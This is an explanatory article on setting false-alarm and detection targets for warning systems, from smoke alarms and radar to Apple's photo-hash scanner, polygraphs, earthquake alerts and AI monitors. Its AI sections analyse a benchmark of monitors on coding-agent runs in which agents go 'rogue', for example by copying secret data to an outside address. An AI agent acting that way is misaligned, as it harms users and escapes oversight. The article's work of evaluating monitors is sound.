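# Setting false-positive and reliability targets for automated warning and monitoring systems

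## What automated warning systems do and the two ways they fail

An automated warning system measures something, compares the measurement with a limit its designers set in advance, and raises an alarm when the measurement passes that limit. Smoke alarms, air-defence radars and medical screening tests all work this way, as do newer programs that monitor the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These systems can fail by staying silent when there is danger or by raising an alarm when there is none. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Somebody therefore has to decide how many of each are tolerable, write that down as a target, and find a way to test whether the finished system meets it.

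### From sensor to response

A household smoke alarm contains nearly every part of a larger warning system. *Smoke Alarms* (Lee and Pineda, 2010), a study by staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes the two main kinds. An ionisation alarm holds a very small quantity of americium-241, a radioactive metal. Its radiation knocks electrons off atoms in the air between two charged plates, creating ions that carry a small, steady current. Smoke particles attach to the ions and the current drops. A photoelectric alarm sends a beam of light past a photocell that sits outside the beam's path. Smoke scatters some of the light onto the cell, which then generates a current.

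In both designs the sensor produces a number, called the score, which tends to be higher when there is more smoke (for the ionisation type, the score is the size of the drop in current). A circuit compares the score with a threshold and sounds the horn if the score is higher. The alarm then triggers a response. In a home, people get up and look, or leave the building; in an industrial plant, the alarm may close a valve automatically. A failure at any step can make the whole system fail. For example, a smoke alarm with a flat battery will miss every fire, however well its designers chose the threshold.

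Both sensors detect particles in the air, not fire itself. Their designers rely on fires usually producing more particles than daily life does. But particles from a frying pan also attach to ions and scatter light, and this overlap causes most of the difficulty in setting targets.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a laboratory tests a smoke alarm 50 times, 25 times with a real fire and 25 times with only cooking. Each test ends in one of four ways. The counts below come from a worked example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science about telling previously seen faces from new ones, but the arithmetic is the same.

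| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 21 correct alarms | 4 misses | 25 |
| Cooking only | 4 false alarms | 21 correct silences | 25 |

The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm, here 21 out of 25, or 84%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set one off, here 4 out of 25, or 16%. Together with the row totals, these two rates determine the whole table, because the misses and correct silences are what remains of each row. Landy notes in *Signal Detection Theory* that doctors call the detection rate "sensitivity" and the share of correct silences "specificity", while statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a miss a Type II error.

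A detection rate is of little use on its own, because an alarm that never stopped sounding would detect all 25 fires. In the encyclopedia's example, a person with no memory scores 100% by answering "yes" to every face, provided that the experimenter shows only faces from the earlier list. Any test of a warning system therefore needs harmless cases as well as dangerous ones. The ratio between them also matters. The laboratory used 25 of each, but a real household cooks thousands of dinners for every kitchen fire, so most of the alarms it hears can be false even when the false-positive rate is low.

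### False alarms, nuisance alarms and close calls

A false alarm, in the broad sense, is any alarm that sounds when the condition the system looks for is absent. Some have no outside cause, such as those from a failing component. Others are nuisance alarms, in which the sensor responds correctly to something real but harmless. Lee and Pineda define a nuisance alarm as an unwanted activation by a stimulus "that is not the result of a potentially hazardous fire", and list cooking particles, steam, dust, insects and tobacco smoke among the sources. Some security engineers use "false alarm" only for malfunctions, so two suppliers' figures may not be comparable. The two kinds need different remedies. A faulty circuit can be repaired, but if cooking sets off a working alarm, the owner has to move it or buy one that is better at distinguishing cooking from a fire.

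In a third case, a correct alarm looks false afterwards. For example, a fire starts in a waste bin, the alarm sounds, and the fire burns itself out without damaging anything but the bin. *False Alarms and Close Calls*, a 2007 paper on weather warnings by Barnes and colleagues, uses the term "close call" for a warning like this, where the event is real but does less harm than people feared. Counting close calls as false alarms penalizes a system for correct warnings. The opposite mistake is at least as tempting, since an operator with an embarrassing record can relabel its false alarms as close calls. The only way to guard against both mistakes is to define what counts as an event before the alarms come in.

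That can be surprisingly hard. Amy Mensch, a fire researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the trouble in a few words in NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*: "cooking is almost a fire". Take a pan of bacon smoking over a high heat. With the cook standing at the stove, the alarm is a nuisance. If the cook has gone out and forgotten the pan, most people would call the same alarm, set off by the same smoke, a warning that came in time. Whether it counts as false depends on the definition:

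- If the event is "something is burning that should not be", the alarm is false in both kitchens.
- If the event is "smoke denser than a stated limit", it is true in both.
- If the event is "heating that will end in a fire unless somebody steps in", it is false in the first kitchen and true in the second, and the sensor has no means of telling the two apart.

Lee and Pineda's phrase "potentially hazardous" leaves this open. The physical facts do not settle it either, so whoever writes the target has to.

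### Why fewer false alarms mean more misses

The easiest thing to change on a given sensor is its alarm threshold. Raising the threshold prevents some false alarms from cooking, but it also causes the alarm to miss some fainter fires. In a project that the Commission began in 1991, investigators collected 32 ionisation alarms whose owners had complained of nuisance alarms. Eight were more sensitive than the average of 125 sensors measured. Lee and Pineda note that a more sensitive alarm would go off more often for any stimulus, whether cooking particles or smoke from a fire.

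A little arithmetic shows how steep the exchange can be. Suppose that the scores of harmless cases scatter around an average of 0 and those of dangerous cases around an average of 2, both in the bell-shaped pattern of the normal distribution and both with a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of 1. The two groups overlap, and a score of 1 could easily have come from either. Three settings of the threshold then give three pairs of rates, which match figures in the encyclopedia's examples:

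1. With the threshold at 0, the system detects 98% of dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 50% of harmless ones.
2. With the threshold at 1, it detects 84% and gives a false alarm in 16%.
3. With the threshold just above 2, it detects 48% and gives a false alarm in 2%.

These can be plotted on a chart with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Point 3 lies close to the left edge and about halfway up, point 2 is higher and a little to the right, and point 1 is near the top in the middle. The curve through them, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the alarm never sounds. It climbs steeply, then flattens toward the top right corner, where the alarm always sounds. A device that sounded at random would produce a straight diagonal line between the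 same two corners.

The trade-off between false alarms and misses changes along the curve. Going from point 2 to point 3 removes 14 false alarms per hundred harmless cases and adds 36 misses per hundred dangerous ones. Going from point 2 to point 1 removes 14 misses and adds 34 false alarms. The curve alone doesn't determine which setting is best because, as Landy shows, the best threshold depends on how common the danger is and how much harm each kind of error does. In airport baggage screening, bombs are very rare, which favors a setting with fewer false alarms, but missing one is a disaster, which favors a setting with fewer misses.

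The three points also show why "percent correct" is a poor way to compare detectors. Averaged over equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, the system is right 74% of the time at point 1 and 84% of the time at point 2. A buyer who saw only those figures would take them for a worse product and a better one, when they are the same product with the dial in two positions. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such problems, avoids the mistake by measuring separately how far apart the two groups of scores lie. The measure is called *d′* ("d prime"), and it is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. It can be worked out from the two rates alone:

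*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-positive rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For point 2 the formula gives about 1 − (−1) = 2, and points 1 and 3 also give about 2. The formula assumes that both groups of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, which is often untrue of real data. For practical comparisons, many analysts prefer the area under the whole curve.

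### What moves the whole curve

To get fewer false alarms without more misses, a designer has to increase *d′*, either by moving the two averages further apart or by reducing the scatter. That takes a better sensor or more information about each case. For example, in *Monostatic Waveform-Domain Passive Radar for Detection and Localization*, a 2026 simulation study, the curve shifts towards the upper left corner as the echo grows stronger relative to the noise, so the detection rate rises at the same false-positive rate. The simulated receiver also combines about 512 successive samples of the signal before it decides. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 27 decibels, a factor of roughly 500, and lets the receiver begin to detect echoes far weaker than the noise around them.

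Since June 2024, new smoke alarm models in the United States have had to pass a cooking test and two additional fire tests, one with smouldering and one with flaming polyurethane foam. In 2016 NIST tested 45 older models from seven manufacturers against these requirements, and none met all of them. *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements* (Mensch, Veley and Cleary, 2024) compares nuisance alarms from four new models and six old ones, mounted on the ceiling of a mock kitchen. The 120 cooking sessions covered ten scenarios, from broiling hamburgers to making dark toast. With the range hood off, the new models sounded in 31% of sessions, old ionisation models in 43%, old photoelectric models in 12% and old models with both sensors in 21%. With the hood on, the rate for every type fell to between 8% and 12%.

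NIST considers this a success because the new alarms respond to more kinds of fire with about the same rate of nuisance alarms. On the chart, they move straight up, onto a better curve. This reading is fair when the old alarms are taken together, but less clearly so for someone replacing a photoelectric alarm. The new alarms respond better to flaming fires, a traditional weakness of photoelectric alarms, but they sounded more than twice as often as that type over an unventilated stove. Some of this difference may reflect a better curve and some only a lower threshold. Cooking tests cannot separate the two because they include no fires.

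The same caution applies to the range hood. Its fan cut the new models' nuisance alarms by about three quarters, but a fan that thins cooking smoke might also thin smoke from a fire. Lee and Pineda list the fan's effect on the detection of cooking fires among the questions that still need research. Fewer false alarms are evidence of a better detector only if someone has checked that the detection rate did not fall.

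### Where the analysis came from

Engineers developing radar between 1938 and 1945 had to distinguish the echo of an enemy aircraft from random noise, part of which came from the motion of electrons inside the receiver. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, a paper on sensory testing, describes this as an early application of signal detection theory. The full mathematical treatment followed in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, whose history Acoustics Today (2021) recounts. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) stated the problem in general form in *The theory of signal detectability*. An observer receives a voltage that varies over a fixed interval and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They asked what method the observer should use and what receiver would carry it out.

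Psychologists in the same group, among them Wilson Tanner, John Swets and David Green, applied the answer to human sight and hearing. Swets later helped apply it to medical diagnosis, according to *John Swets*, an award citation from the Association for Psychological Science. Meanwhile, the armed forces were already building radars. In December 1952 the US Air Force gave Project Lincoln, a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, less than five months to deliver ten radar sets for the far north of Alaska. *Distant-Early-Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000) describes the effort to make such radars detect aircraft automatically.

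### What a target has to state

Two newer kinds of warning system concern AI. An AI monitor is an automated check that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and flags or blocks some of them. A tripwire is a condition that a developer or government states in advance and that is supposed to trigger a fixed response when detected, such as a pause in training or stronger safeguards. Both can miss events and give false alarms. Defining the event is often harder than for a smoke alarm, because no instrument measures an intention to deceive the way a light beam measures smoke.

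A testable target for any of these systems must state four things: the event, the permitted error rate, the unit of counting (such as per test, per hour or per user) and the method of checking. The cooking test for new smoke alarms includes all four. Two standard hamburgers broil 10 feet from the alarm, and the event is the alarm sounding while the smoke blocks no more than 1.5% of a light beam per foot. The permitted number is zero per test, and a recognised laboratory does the checking at the manufacturer's expense.

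Even a target this exact can guarantee less than a buyer would expect. The NIST kitchen was much smaller than the official test room and had the alarms closer to the stove. With the hood off, models that had passed the hamburger test sounded in 46% of hamburger sessions and 83% of bacon sessions. These models still met the standard, because it limits alarms only in one room, with one food, up to one density of smoke. It doesn't limit how often an alarm may sound in a year of ordinary cooking.

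## What a false-alarm rate counts, and why rare events make most alarms false

Every false-alarm figure divides the number of false alarms by some other quantity, such as harmless cases, total alarms, hours or accounts. The smoke-alarm standard, for example, counts false alarms per cooking test. A buyer who does not know the divisor cannot compare two systems or tell whether either meets its target.

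### Three measures and one abbreviation

Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, explains the problem to managers of US defence and homeland-security programmes with an imaginary machine that screens air cargo for explosives. The machine examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain a threat. It raises an alarm for 90 of the dangerous items and for 500 of the harmless ones. Suppose the screening takes 50 hours. There are then three ways to express the same 500 false alarms:

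| Measure | What it divides the 500 false alarms by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 10,000 harmless items | 5% |
| False-alarm ratio | 590 alarms, true and false | 85% |
| False alarms per hour | 50 hours of operation | 10 per hour |

A developer who tests the machine on known items usually quotes the 5%. The operator who opens the flagged boxes finds nothing in 85% of them. A manager can use the hourly figure to work out how many people are needed to do the checking.

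The abbreviation FAR can stand for any of the three. Cazares uses it for false alarms per unit of time, area or distance, as does *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories. She warns that some defence documents use FAR, the false-positive rate and the predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) interchangeably. Weather forecasters have a similar problem, because "false alarm rate" and "false alarm ratio" have the same initials. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier paper by the same researchers, who had written "rate" where they meant "ratio". It also reports a survey of the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007, in which 10 of the 26 articles using these terms used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

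The same researchers suggest replacing "false alarm rate" with "probability of false detection" and "false alarm ratio" with "probability of false alarm". But Cazares and many radar engineers already use "probability of false alarm" for the false-positive rate, so that name could cause the same confusion in a different field. Their other recommendation, that authors state how they calculated the figure, is safer.

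### Choosing the unit

A false-positive rate can be calculated only if the harmless cases can be counted, and for some systems they can't. Cazares describes a system that travels ahead of a convoy and scans the road for buried bombs. An alarm where there is no bomb is a false alarm, but there is no way to count the times the system correctly gave no alarm, because a road has no natural units. An analyst could divide it into sections, but the rate would then depend on their length. Suppose the system gives five false alarms over a kilometre of safe road. With 10-metre sections, the false-positive rate is 5%. With one-metre sections it is 0.5%, and with one-centimetre sections 0.005%, although the detector is the same. For systems like this, a count of false alarms per kilometre or per hour is less misleading.

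Other systems make decisions at fixed intervals, so a false-positive rate can be converted directly into a number of false alarms per day. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 programs that look for signs of tampering in industrial sensor data, using data from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium and from a simulated chemical plant. Both supplied one set of readings every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A program that makes a decision on every set would give a control-room operator about three false alarms a day at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 29 at 1%.

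These figures are upper limits for some of the programs. One, a neural network, scores a whole window of readings at a time and produces only about one score for every 20 from a program that scores each set of readings separately. With about 144 scores a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would give a false alarm roughly once a week. Two programs with the same false-positive rate can therefore differ greatly in how often they give false alarms.

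Detection rates also depend on what is being counted. Blakely reports the share of disturbed readings that each program flagged, not the share of disturbances it detected. In one test on the real facility's data, with an artificial oscillation in the flow, the best classical statistical method flagged only 6% of the disturbed readings. But an hour-long oscillation would cover 120 sets of readings, and at that rate about seven of them would raise an alarm, which might be enough for an operator.

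The same alert can count as correct or false depending on the unit. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on recorded runs of AI coding agents, which carry out software tasks in a series of steps. In "rogue" runs, the agent departs from its task at a known step and does something harmful, such as copying secret data to an outside address. One monitor, StaticGuard, compares each step with 847 text patterns. Counted per run, it detected 86% of the rogue runs, but more than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Those alerts are false alarms when counted per step, and a person who investigated one immediately would have found the agent doing its job.

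### How small rates add up

A low rate per check can become a high rate per day or per task. If a check has a false-positive rate of *p*, it correctly stays silent in a harmless case with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* checks err independently of one another, they all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% over ten independent checks and over 99% over a hundred. For *n* checks with a false-alarm rate of *p* each, this chance is close to *np* when *np* is small. Designers can use this approximation to work backwards from a target. If they want at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in a task with 1,000 checks, each check can have a rate of only about 1 in 100,000.

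LLMJudge, the best-balanced monitor in *StepShield*, uses a language model to read each step in context. It wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean runs. Runs in the benchmark average about 13 steps, so if errors are independent and equally likely at each step, the false-alarm rate is about 0.45% per step. At that rate, it would raise a false alarm in more than a third of clean 100-step runs. A buyer whose agents run longer tasks than the benchmark's therefore cannot rely on the 5.6% figure.

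Independence is often doubtful, since checks that read the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If ten checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, always raise false alarms together, the chance of at least one false alarm stays at 5%. If no two ever raise one on the same occasion, the chance is 50%. In general, the chance lies between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates, capped at 100%. The average is half a false alarm each time all ten checks run, however dependent they are, and dependence affects only whether the false alarms come one at a time or in bunches.

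Factory inspectors often ask how long a system will run before its first false signal. On a control chart, an inspector plots a measurement, such as the diameter of a bolt, and investigates when a point falls more than three standard deviations from the average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and nothing is wrong, 0.27% of samples will still do so. Let *L* be the average number of samples up to and including the first false signal. The first sample always counts as one. With probability 1 − *p* it gives no signal, and the wait starts again from the beginning. So:

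*L* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/*p*

For *p* = 0.0027, *L*, which engineers call the average run length, is about 370. Sampling once an hour therefore gives a false signal about every 15 days. Sampling every 30 seconds gives one about every three hours, provided that successive readings are independent. The wait varies a great deal. Half of all first false signals come within 257 samples, so an early one is weak evidence of badly set limits.

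### Waiting for several hits: Apple's photograph scanner

A designer can reverse the effect by requiring several hits before the system raises an alarm. In ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false hit is 40%, but the chance of at least two is 9% and of at least three about 1%.

Apple relied on this arithmetic in August 2021, when it announced a plan to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photographs uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Software on the phone would compute a code for each picture, called a perceptual hash, designed to still match after the picture was resized or cropped. The system would compare these codes with those of known illegal images. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) reports that tests of this comparison produced three false matches in 100 million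 harmless photographs and none in about 500,000 images of adult pornography.

Apple planned for a much worse rate of one false match per million photographs and set a threshold of 30 matches. Below the threshold, the system's encryption would prevent Apple from reading or even counting the matches. Above it, human reviewers would examine low-resolution copies of the matching pictures. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion.

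This claim can be checked using the average number of false matches in a library of *n* photographs, λ, which is *n* divided by a million. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more false matches is close to λ³⁰e^−λ/30! when λ is small. For a library of 10,000 photographs, a threshold of one match would wrongly flag about 1% of accounts. With a threshold of 30, the chance is below one in 10⁹⁰, and it reaches one in a trillion only when the library holds nearly six million photographs. These figures are consistent with Apple's statement that it assumed libraries larger than any that existed.

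Apple says its assumed rate includes a safety margin of "two orders of magnitude", but one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate. Also, zero matches in 500,000 pornographic images does not rule out a true rate of up to about six per million for such images, which is higher than the worst case Apple assumed. Neither point changes the result much. Even at six per million, a library would need close to a million pornographic images before its chance of being wrongly flagged reached one in a trillion.

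The independence assumption matters far more. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters*, a critique of the design, objects that outsiders knew nothing about Apple's test photographs and that the hash might behave differently on different kinds of image. People also take many nearly identical pictures of the same scene, and a hash that ignores small changes may well give them all the same code. As an extreme case, suppose photographs always came in bursts of 30 that either all matched or all failed to match, and the system counted each photograph separately. A library of 10,000 photographs would contain about 333 bursts, and its chance of a wrong flag would be about 1 in 3,000.

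Deliberate attacks would also break the assumption, because an attacker who knew how the hash worked might make harmless pictures that matched it. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, Apple planned to run a second hash on the matching pictures before anyone looked at them. Daring Fireball's *Apple Publishes FAQ for Their New Child Safety Features (PDF)* (2021) quotes Apple as saying that it would not disable the account or file a report if the flagged images turned out not to be known CSAM.

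The threshold also has a price in misses, since an account with 29 matching pictures would raise no alarm.

News coverage of the plan also confused the units. PetaPixel's *Apple Confirms it Will Scan iPhone Photo Libraries to Protect Children* (2021) quotes Apple as promising less than a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging a given account. Apple derives the figure in its threat review, where it gives the chance per account and mentions no period. Snopes' *Did Apple Say It Would Scan iPhones for Child Sexual Abuse Imagery?* presents it as the yearly chance of wrongly flagging a photograph. That cannot be right, because the rate Apple measured per photograph was 30,000 times higher.

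False alarms do not seem to have been the main reason Apple dropped the plan. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, feared that governments could abuse the system for mass surveillance. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that customers and some Apple employees also criticised it. Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and later scrapped the plan. In a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, Apple's privacy director Erik Neuenschwander wrote that scanning everyone's stored photographs would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to wider surveillance. A lower false-positive rate would not have addressed the concern that such a system might be used to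 search for other things.

### Predictive value and Bayes' rule

Daring Fireball asked how many correctly flagged accounts Apple would have to review. Nobody knew, because the number of iCloud libraries containing illegal images was unknown. The share of alarms that are true also depends on that number, the base rate.

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* cases, *Nb* are dangerous, and the system detects *Nbd* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are harmless, and they produce *N*(1 − *b*)*f* false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels the *N* and gives the predictive value:

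predictive value = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the general formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence.

Suppose a system examines ten million cases, of which 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. With a detection rate of 90%, it detects 90 of the 100 dangerous cases. With a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, it also raises about 10,000 false alarms on the 9,999,900 harmless cases, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are true.

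Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even a system that caught all 100 dangerous cases would have a predictive value of only 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise it to about 8%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate times the detection rate, which here is nine in a million.

Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a network that writes a million log entries a day and has two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten entries, for a base rate of 20 in a million. Suppose a detector flags all 20 entries and wrongly flags only one harmless entry in 100,000. It gives 20 true alarms and ten false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are true. If the false-positive rate is one in 1,000 instead,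 it gives about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate is what limits an intrusion detector's usefulness.

His example also depends on whether detection is counted per trace or per break-in. Each break-in leaves ten traces, so a detector that catches 70% of traces would very probably catch at least one from each break-in, unless it tends to miss them all together. False alarms don't fall in the same way, because every harmless entry is another opportunity for one.

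The US National Academies made a similar calculation for lie detectors in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its hypothetical example has 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies, and a test with an area of 0.90 under its ROC curve. (A perfect test would score 1 and a random one 0.5.) With a threshold that catches eight of the ten spies, 1,598 innocent employees also fail, so about one failure in 200 is a spy. With a much stricter threshold, only 39 innocent people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. Both results were unacceptable, and the committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it in screening their employees.

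### The base rate behind StepShield's 60%

A published predictive value can be trusted only if the base rate used to calculate it is realistic. Felicia and colleagues report a predictive value of 60% for LLMJudge. They measured its detection and false-alarm rates on 108 rogue and 108 clean runs, then calculated the predictive value for a base rate of 8.1%. Cazares recommends this kind of procedure because a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases costs much less than one in which dangerous cases are as rare as in reality.

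The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in the benchmark's larger test set (639 of 7,935). Felicia and colleagues call this deliberately conservative and compare it with failure rates of 24% to 82% from other benchmarks. But those benchmarks present agents with risky situations or harmful requests to see what they do, so their failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. Felicia and colleagues also say they generated runs artificially partly because "genuine rogue events are too rare for statistical evaluation". If so, the base rate in real use is probably far below 8.1%.

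Keeping LLMJudge's detection rate at 95.4% and its false-positive rate at 5.6%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of runs that are rogue | Predictive value | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test itself) | 94% | 0.06 |
| 8.1% | 60% | 0.7 |
| 1% | 15% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 59 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 587 |

The 60% figure is calculated correctly, but it would mislead a company whose agents go wrong once in a thousand runs, because about 98% of that company's alarms would be false.

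The 5.6% false-positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only six errors in 108 clean runs. The true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 12%. At an 8.1% base rate, that range puts the predictive value between roughly 42% and 76%. The clean runs were also close copies of rogue ones, except that the agent carried out the task faithfully. Ordinary work may look less suspicious and cause fewer false alarms, or it may contain unusual steps that the benchmark lacks and cause more.

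StaticGuard flagged 86% of the rogue runs, but also 78% of the clean ones. At a base rate of 8.1%, its predictive value is 8.9%, so an alert barely changes the probability that a run is rogue.

### Is a warning system with mostly false alarms useless?

Cazares argues that managers should not reject a system solely because most of its alarms are false, as some do. When threats are very rare, even a strong detector will have a low predictive value, but its alarms can still show people where to look. In the example with ten million cases, the system narrows the search to about 10,090 cases, which include 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. An alarm raises the probability that a given case is dangerous from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112, a nearly 900-fold increase.

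Whether this is worth having depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm and how much harm a miss does. At one minute per check, a small team could work through the 10,090 alarms in a total of 168 hours, or less than two hours for each dangerous case found. If each check took an investigator a full day, finding each dangerous case would take about 112 working days. That might be reasonable for a bomb on an aircraft but not for a stolen bicycle. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes in its guide to checking forecasts that deliberately over-warning of a rare event may be justified when a miss would do serious harm, as with fog at airports.

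Cazares proposes using the cargo machine's alarms only to decide which items go through a second, more expensive scanner. In her example, the first machine flags 590 items, 90 of which contain a threat, so the base rate for the second scanner is 15% instead of 1%. The second scanner confirms 88 of the 90 threats and gives 25 false alarms. The share of final alarms that are true rises from 15% to 78%, while the overall detection rate falls only from 90% to 88%. The numbers are invented, and the gain would be smaller if both scanners tended to make the same mistakes.

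The polygraph is a harder case, because there was no easy and accurate second test for the 1,606 people who failed. Clearing each of them would have taken a long investigation, and innocent employees would have suffered from being under suspicion.

How much harm an AI monitor's false alarms do depends largely on what happens after each alarm. Suppose LLMJudge monitors a million runs, of which 1,000 are rogue. It raises about 57,000 alarms, and 954 of them are true. If a person can check an alarm in five minutes, finding each rogue run takes about five hours of work, which is worthwhile if the agent was about to delete a company's database. But if the monitor stops the agent automatically and nobody checks, it also halts about 56,000 legitimate tasks.

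The argument for tolerating false alarms assumes that people keep checking them properly. Cazares warns that operators who receive mostly false alarms may respond late, ignore the system or switch it off. In that case, the detection rate measured in the laboratory no longer describes how many threats they will stop.

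## How an acceptable false-alarm rate is chosen

A detector's ROC curve shows which pairs of detection rate and false-positive rate are available. Designers mostly choose among them in one of four ways: weighing the consequences of missed events against those of false alarms, setting a ceiling on false alarms, counting the people available to check alarms, or comparing the system with whatever did the job before. These methods can lead to very different targets for the same detector.

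### Weighing the cost of each error

Suppose that a reading leaves a probability *p* that the danger is real. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm. Let C_M be the loss that a timely alarm would avert, after subtracting the cost of responding to it. Raising the alarm loses C_F if there is no danger, so it costs (1 − *p*)C_F on average. Staying silent loses C_M if there is, so it costs *p*C_M on average. The alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)C_F is less than *p*C_M, which rearranges to:

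*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If C_M is 99 times C_F, the threshold is 1%. The system should then sound an alarm whenever a reading indicates a more than 1% chance of danger, although about 99 out of 100 alarms just above that threshold will be false.

Most detectors produce a score, not a probability. Bayes' rule turns the condition into one on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among dangerous cases than among harmless ones. With a base rate of *b*, the system should raise an alarm when:

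likelihood ratio > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

Take the detector whose harmless scores average 0 and whose dangerous scores average 2, and suppose that one case in 100 is dangerous. With C_M still at 99 times C_F, the right-hand side is exactly 1. The likelihood ratio reaches 1 where the two bell curves cross, at a score of 1. The table gives the cost of 10,000 cases, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 99:

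| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sounds | 0 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Just above 2 | 198 | 52 | 5,346 |
| 1 | 1,584 | 16 | 3,168 |
| 0 | 4,950 | 2 | 5,148 |
| Always sounds | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |

At the setting where errors cost the least, 95% of the alarms are false. Raising the threshold to just above 2 to reduce that share would increase the cost of the system's errors by 69%.

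The rule favours few alarms when dangerous cases are rare enough. Suppose a miss still counts as much as 99 false alarms, but only one case in 100,000 is dangerous. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed about 1,010 to justify an alarm, which puts the threshold near 4.5. At that threshold the detector catches fewer than 1% of the dangerous cases and is hardly worth using.

### Why earthquake alerts should often be false

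Earthquake early-warning systems detect earthquakes that have already begun. Sensors near the fault pick up the first waves, a computer estimates the location and magnitude, and people farther away get a message seconds before the strong shaking arrives. To study how accurate such alerts could be, Minson, Baltay and colleagues simulated 10 million earthquakes across California in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019). They assumed a system that had each earthquake's exact magnitude and location from the first instant. It still made many mistakes, because ground shaking varies by about a factor of two around the expected level, even for earthquakes of the same size at the same distance.

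For a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of the acceleration of gravity, a policy of sending alerts only when the expected shaking exceeds that level, which means when damage is at least 50% likely, missed 72% of the damaging earthquakes. It missed so many because small earthquakes are so common. Earthquakes one magnitude unit smaller are about ten times as common and produce roughly half the shaking at a given distance. So for every earthquake whose expected shaking is right at the damage level, there are about ten whose expected shaking is half as strong. About 16% of those will exceed the damage level anyway, and the user gets no alert for them.

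To find a better policy, Minson and colleagues define *r* as the cost of the preventable damage divided by the cost of the protective action. The user pays for the action after every alert, true or false. C_F is therefore the cost of acting, C_M is the damage minus that cost, and the general rule becomes "act when the probability of damage exceeds 1/*r*". Their formula for the saving, compared with having no warning system, can be written as:

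saving = *D* × [1 − 1/(*rV*)]

Here *D* is the share of damaging earthquakes that an alert precedes, and *V* is the predictive value. The table applies the formula to three users. The rates in the first three rows, the 79% in the last row and the savings of 28% and 80% come from the study. The other figures follow from the formula.

| Alert when damage is at least this likely | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Saving, *r* = 100 | Saving, *r* = 5 | Saving, *r* = 2 |
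|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% | −116% |

Getting under a desk takes little effort, so *r* is large and a person gains most from a low threshold, even if four of every five alerts are false. The US Geological Survey's news release *Earthquake Early Warning* lists other easy precautions, such as slowing trains and putting down saws or chemicals. The column for *r* = 5 fits an example in the 2019 study, in which a printer can stop the presses for $200 to prevent a $1,000 jam. He does best with a threshold of about 20%. At *r* = 2, a low threshold is worse than having no system.

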